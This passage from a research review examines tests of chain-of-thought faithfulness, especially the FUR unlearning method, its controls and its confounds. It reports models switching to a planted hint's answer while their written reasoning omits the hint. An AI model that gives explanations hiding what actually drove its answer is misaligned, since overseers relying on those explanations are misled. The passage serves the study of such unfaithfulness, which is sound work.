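In December 2025, Zaman and Srivastava applied FUR to chains of thought that had failed the planted-hint test because the model switched to the hinted answer without crediting the hint. The hint was a professor's opinion, an answer in the prompt's metadata, or black squares marking one option. They left the hint in the prompt while running FUR.

FUR could use only the chains that were not empty and whose answer matched the direct answer. These are the totals for three datasets and all three kinds of hint:

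| Model | Failed the hint test | Usable for FUR | Faithful according to FUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 745 | 400 | 304 (76%) |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 2,503 | 122 | 94 (77%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4,570 | 3,155 | 809 (26%) |

The 77% rate for LLaMA-3-8B is based on only 5% of its failed chains, largely because the model often wrote an empty or broken chain when the prompt contained a hint. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, has by far the most usable chains and the lowest rate. On StrategyQA with the professor's hint, FUR found none of Gemma-3-4B's 83 usable chains faithful, compared with 47 of 56 for LLaMA-3.2-3B.

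In a sample of 100 chains that Zaman and Srivastava labeled by hand, the model that classified whether a chain credited the hint found only 31% of those that did, so some chains in the table should not have failed. They repeated the analysis using only chains that contained no words from the hint, and the overall pattern was the same.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The results clearly show that the two tests disagree, but are weaker evidence that the chains are faithful. The model switched to each of these answers only after seeing a hint. If the hint was barely enough to change the answer, a small disturbance to the model might change it back, whichever sentence FUR unlearned.

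They also ran the filler tokens test on the failed chains, and it found 41% of LLaMA-3.2-3B's chains faithful. Comparing this with FUR's 76% is misleading, because the two tests select for nearly opposite cases. The filler tokens test counts a chain as faithful if the answer changes without the chain. FUR probably excludes many such chains, because it leaves out those whose answer differs from the direct answer.

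### Training toward one kind of faithfulness

The planted-hint study compares tests on existing chains. In May 2026, Sun and colleagues asked whether training a model to do better on one test also improves its results on others. Their method, FaithMATE, samples 40 chains for each question, scores them on one test and keeps the best and the worst. It then trains the model either to imitate the best chain (supervised fine-tuning) or to prefer it to the worst (direct preference optimization). The FUR-style score is the share of steps that change the answer when unlearned, and the text-based scores measure how much the original answer's probability falls when the chain is altered.

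Sun and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B on OpenbookQA and on LogiQA, a set of logic questions. Training on a text-based score raised the FUR-style score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the FUR-style score raised the text-based scores, including CC-SHAP, in 24 of 30 cases on OpenbookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. They conclude that the FUR-style score is more reliable to train on.

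That conclusion depends on leaving out one run. They excluded LLaMA-3.1-8B with supervised fine-tuning from the 23 of 25 because it did so badly on LogiQA, but they kept the same model and training method in the 40 of 48. In the excluded run, four of the five text-based scores fell. Including it gives 24 of 30 on LogiQA and 48 of 60 overall, or 80%, compared with 83% in the other direction. On these counts, neither kind of training transfers more consistently.

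The gains were also small. Training on the filler tokens score, the best text-based target, raised the FUR-style score by an average of 0.040 on OpenbookQA and 0.026 on LogiQA, or about four and three more steps in every hundred. The weakest targets raised it by about 0.01. Before training, the FUR-style scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.22 on OpenbookQA and from 0.22 to 0.51 on LogiQA. Training on the FUR-style score raised the early answering and filler tokens scores by about 0.02, but on OpenbookQA it lowered the paraphrasing score in four of six runs.

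Training on a text-based score sometimes lowered the FUR-style score. This happened in five of the eight such runs for Gemma-3-4B on LogiQA, and the 95% confidence intervals for all five exclude zero. Sun and colleagues calculated intervals for only one other combination of model and dataset, LLaMA-3.1-8B on OpenbookQA, so it is hard to tell how many of the other changes are larger than chance would produce.

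Even a reliable link would not show that the tests measure the same thing, because every training run on OpenbookQA also made the model more accurate, and a general improvement could raise several scores at once. When Sun and colleagues listed the 20 chains from Qwen2.5-7B that improved most on each test, the FUR-style list shared only one to three chains with each text-based list. This suggests that the tests respond to mostly different changes.

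The experiment also cannot show which test's score comes closest to genuine faithfulness, as Sun (2026) acknowledges in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes the FaithMATE study. Other researchers have built test cases in which they decide in advance what counts as faithful, but Sun notes that those labels depend on the task and intervention.

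## Does a changed answer show that the model used the step?

When unlearning a step changes the answer, Tutek and colleagues infer that the model was using that step when it first answered. The inference needs three premises:

1. Unlearning removed the information in the step and little else.
2. The answer changed because that information was gone.
3. The direct answer comes from the same reasoning as the answer the model gives after writing a chain of thought.

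### Stronger unlearning changes more answers

The main evidence that the missing information changed the answer is the correlation of 0.889 between efficacy and FF-HARD in the learning-rate trials. Tutek and colleagues argue that if unlearning had targeted information irrelevant to the question, the answers would have stayed the same. That assumes irrelevant damage leaves answers alone, and their own trials give reason to doubt it. These are the results for LLaMA-3-8B on 30 StrategyQA questions, in percent:

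| Learning rate | Efficacy | Specificity | FF-HARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 4.6 | 99.2 | 6.7 |
| 0.000005 | 16.0 | 98.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.00001 | 39.4 | 94.8 | 33.3 |
| 0.00003 | 69.5 | 78.9 | 86.7 |
| 0.00005 | 77.0 | 67.4 | 90.0 |
| 0.0001 | 80.6 | 59.5 | 96.7 |

At the highest rate, FF-HARD is 96.7%, but the modified copies also change about 40% of their answers to other questions. On a yes-or-no dataset, a model answering at random would change about half of its answers. Across all trials, FF-HARD correlates with specificity at about −0.76, so general damage could produce much of the pattern that Tutek and colleagues attribute to faithful reasoning.

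The lower learning rates are better evidence for their view. For LLaMA-3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, raising the rate from 0.000005 to 0.00003 increased FF-HARD from 10% to 77%. Specificity stayed at about 97%, so damage to the model's answers on other questions can't explain the increase.

Tutek and colleagues also had the modified copies write new chains of thought. GPT-4o mini compared each new chain with the original and judged that the two argued for different answers in 67% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Tutek and colleagues conclude that the model had used the unlearned steps internally.

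This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sample includes only cases in which the copy gave the same new answer with and without a chain. Every new chain in the sample therefore led to a different answer from the original one. If general damage had pushed a copy toward another answer, the copy could also write an argument for that answer. In one published example, a single training pass moved all of LLaMA-3-8B's probability away from its original answer, before either of FUR's safeguards had any effect, and the new chain argued against that answer.

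### Unlearning an unrelated sentence

A better check is to unlearn something that should not affect the answer. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026) repeated FUR with two such controls.

The irrelevant-step control unlearns a sentence from elsewhere in the dataset's chains instead of the real step. This sentence is similar in length to the real step and shares as few content words with it as possible. The word-shuffle control unlearns the real step with its words in random order, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys the statement.

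Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran FUR and both controls on three LLaMA models and four of the original five datasets. The table gives the percentage of chains for which unlearning changed the answer, with the real step first, the irrelevant step second and the shuffled step third:

| Dataset | LLaMA-3.2-3B | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaMA-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 68.2 / 36.4 / 56.6 | 40.6 / 22.3 / 27.4 | 14.2 / 13.8 / 12.8 |
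| OpenbookQA | 69.6 / 41.7 / 51.8 | 43.1 / 23.9 / 28.9 | 25.0 / 17.8 / 16.0 |
| Sports | 63.1 / 62.5 / 50.0 | 26.9 / 17.0 / 19.3 | 26.8 / 22.2 / 23.2 |
| StrategyQA | 69.4 / 41.6 / 45.7 | 34.4 / 25.3 / 23.1 | 25.0 / 29.7 / 29.7 |
| Average | 67.6 / 45.6 / 51.0 | 36.3 / 22.1 / 24.7 | 22.8 / 20.9 / 20.4 |

In the 3B model, unlearning an irrelevant sentence changed about two-thirds as many answers as unlearning the real step. It changed about 60% as many in the 8B model and almost as many in the 70B model.

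In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked which object refracts light and chose eyeglasses over mirrors, a silver bowl and television sets. Unlearning the last step of its chain, "Eyeglasses (A) are a great example of an object that refracts light", changed the answer, and so did unlearning "It could take years or even decades for them to decompose naturally."

Mitsuhashi and colleagues report that the irrelevant-sentence control had only 11% of FUR's efficacy. The real step therefore lost little of its probability, so its erasure does not explain the control's effect. Specificity was also above 95% in most cases, so these interventions were acceptable by FUR's own checks.

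They propose subtracting the control from the original score:

Δ = FF-HARD − FF-HARD under the control

With the irrelevant-step control, the average Δ is 22.0 points for the 3B model, 14.2 for the 8B model and 1.9 for the 70B model. With the word-shuffle control, it is 16.6, 11.6 and 2.3. In the two smaller models, then, unlearning the real step has an effect beyond that of unlearning in general. Most of this extra effect disappears when the step's words are shuffled, which suggests that it depends on what the step states as well as on its vocabulary.

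Like FUR, the controls changed more answers when chains were longer. Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that the side effects of unlearning explain much of why FF-HARD rises with chain length.

The 70B result is harder to interpret. Mitsuhashi and colleagues used the 8B model's learning rate without searching for a better one, so unlearning may have been too weak to erase the real step. But it was strong enough to affect the model, since the irrelevant-step control changed nearly as many answers at 70B as at 8B. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to reach an answer and so depend less on any one fact, but they did not test this.

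Neither control is perfectly neutral, so subtracting it is only a rough correction. If the model can work out the original statement from the shuffled words, unlearning them erases some of the content the control was meant to preserve. An irrelevant sentence may also contain useful knowledge, especially in Sports. Unlearning some sentences may also change the parameters more than unlearning others. The model would have been unlikely to write a sentence about decomposition in the middle of an argument about refraction, and lowering the probability of such a sentence may affect the model differently from unlearning one it had just written.

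### Damage that other questions do not reveal

An irrelevant sentence can change many answers even when specificity is high, partly because specificity is an average for one modified copy, while FF-HARD counts a changed answer from any step in the chain.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate, although neither paper does so; the calculation here is original. For LLaMA-3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, Tutek and colleagues report a specificity of 98.1%, so a modified copy changes 1.9% of its answers to other questions. The average chain has 7.25 steps. If each step had an independent 1.9% chance of changing the tested answer, the share of chains with at least one change would be

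1 − 0.981^7.25 ≈ 0.13

or 13%. The irrelevant-step control changed 36.4%.

The 13% estimate is probably too low, because Mitsuhashi and colleagues count a change after any of the five training passes, while the specificity figure is an average over passes. Treating the passes as independent would raise the estimate to about 50%, but that is too high, because each pass continues from the one before. Random changes could therefore explain between about a third and all of the control's effect.

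Any effect that random changes don't explain may be damage concentrated on the question being tested. FUR trains the copy on text that begins with that question and its answer options, while the retain set comes from other questions. Unlearning could therefore disrupt how the model responds to the refraction question while leaving specificity close to 100%.

A changed answer is especially hard to interpret when the unlearned step names the answer. Unlearning "Eyeglasses (A) are a great example of an object that refracts light" makes the word "Eyeglasses" less likely after a question that lists eyeglasses as option A. The direct-answer prompt contains the same question and options, so the unlearned copy of the model may have learned to avoid that option without losing any knowledge of refraction.

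The irrelevant-step control usually misses this effect because its sentence does not name the chosen option. The word-shuffle control keeps the name, so it captures at least part of the effect. A more direct control would unlearn a sentence that names the option but gives no reason for choosing it, such as "Eyeglasses (A) are sold in many shops." If that changed the answer as often as unlearning the real step did, the change would probably not depend on the stated reason.

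### FF-HARD is not a lower bound

These results undermine the claim by Tutek and colleagues that FF-HARD is a lower bound. A lower bound may miss faithful chains, but it must not count unfaithful ones. The irrelevant-step control shows that an intervention can pass the specificity checks and still change the answer for reasons unrelated to the step, so FF-HARD could be too low or too high.

The subtracted score is not a lower bound either. In the 8B model, unlearning the real step changed the answer for 36.3% of chains, and unlearning the irrelevant step changed it for 22.1%. Therefore, at least 14.2% of chains changed with the real step but not with the irrelevant one. The share would be larger if some chains changed only with the irrelevant step, but the published totals do not include the overlap.

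Even for those chains, unlearning a different irrelevant sentence might have changed the answer. A chain whose answer changed under both conditions could still be faithful, because a model can rely on the fact stated in the chain and also change its answer easily. Repeating the control with many irrelevant sentences for each step would show whether unlearning the step affects the answer more than unlearning an irrelevant sentence usually does.

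### Removing knowledge or suppressing it

Unlearning also may not remove information at all. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models to forget ten well-known concepts each. They then restored parts of the original models, a few layers at a time, and measured how much knowledge came back, with 1 meaning full recovery.

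Restoring the second feed-forward matrices, which are thought to store facts, recovered almost nothing (a score below 0.001). The score rose to 0.8 or more after restoring the signals that select what to read from those matrices in only the last two or three layers. Hong and colleagues conclude that the knowledge was still in the model and that training had changed how the model retrieved it.

This result does not transfer directly to FUR. Hong and colleagues used other unlearning methods in the restoration experiment. FUR updates only the second feed-forward matrices, so it cannot directly change the parameters that control retrieval. But changing those matrices in one layer alters the input to later layers, which may change what they retrieve. In a separate experiment, Hong and colleagues did include FUR's method, NPO+KL, and found that answers to unrelated questions changed more as the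 models forgot more of the target concept.

Suppression may be enough for FUR's purposes. If the copy can no longer retrieve the fact that refraction bends light, a changed answer is evidence that the fact mattered. This inference fails if training suppresses only the wording. Efficacy cannot rule this out, because it measures the probability of the original sentence in its original place.

*FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "superficial unlearning" for methods that leave connected knowledge in place or erase unrelated knowledge. It found that existing methods do not reliably avoid this. After unlearning, a copy of the model may be less likely to write "Refract means to bend light" but still know that lenses bend light. The original chain may therefore have been faithful even if the copy's answer stays the same. If the answer changes, the cause may be something other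 than the missing fact. Asking the copy about refraction in different words would be a better check of whether it lost the fact than efficacy alone.

### Whether both answers come from the same reasoning

Even perfectly erasing a step would show only whether the model's direct answer, given without a chain of thought, depends on that step. Tutek and colleagues extend the result to the chain of thought only where the model gives the same answer with and without it.

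This filter keeps FUR from testing chains that change the model's answer, which are the clearest cases of a chain making a difference. Phi-3-mini got 61% of Sports questions right without a chain and 79% with one, so the chain must have changed at least 18% of its answers.

Tutek and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They reply that it is reasonable to suppose the reasoning matches only when the answers match. They also have a good reason for not testing the answer given after a chain. A modified copy writes a different chain, and the new text alone might change the answer. For future work, they suggest giving the modified copy a chain and checking whether its answer stays the same when the wording changes. This could bring back the excluded questions, but it would also bring back the problem of separating the effect of the text from that of the parameters.

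The reply justifies the filter but doesn't show that the reasoning is the same. On a yes-or-no question, two unrelated lines of reasoning can easily reach the same answer.

Zaman and Srivastava's planted-hint study also gives some reason to think that the text of a chain itself influences the answer. They took chains that models had written after seeing a professor's hint, kept only those that did not mention the hint, and placed them after the same questions without the hint. The chains raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three small models on all three datasets. A model that answers directly has no such text to draw on. However, the hint had changed the answer in all of these cases, so the text may matter less on the questions that FUR keeps.

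### Checking the test on constructed cases

The most direct way to check FUR would be to test it on explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built such cases by editing the facts stored in models. For the question of whether Rihanna is a singer, they stored the false fact that she is a researcher in one copy of a model and that she is a lawyer in another. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is then a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second.

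A good test should score a faithful explanation higher than an unfaithful one. Zaman and Srivastava measured how often each test does this, counting ties as half, so random scores would get 50%. They compared six tests, not including FUR, on fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and questions that need several facts. The filler-tokens test did best overall, and tests that give a continuous score generally did better than those that give a yes or no.

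Most of their experiments put the false fact in the prompt, which would not suit FUR because unlearning changes the parameters. But they also used MEMIT, which edits the parameters directly, and FUR could use such cases. In the copy that treats Rihanna as a researcher, unlearning the researcher sentence should change the answer more often than unlearning the lawyer sentence. This would be a much closer comparison than one with a sentence about decomposition, because the two sentences are almost identical and equally relevant to the question.

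The labels would still depend on the edit working. Xie, Cao and colleagues found in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* that edited models can still produce the original fact even when the edit scores almost perfectly on standard measures. If the copy still treats Rihanna as a singer in some contexts, the sentence calling her a researcher may not be the real reason for its answer, and a low FUR score could be correct.
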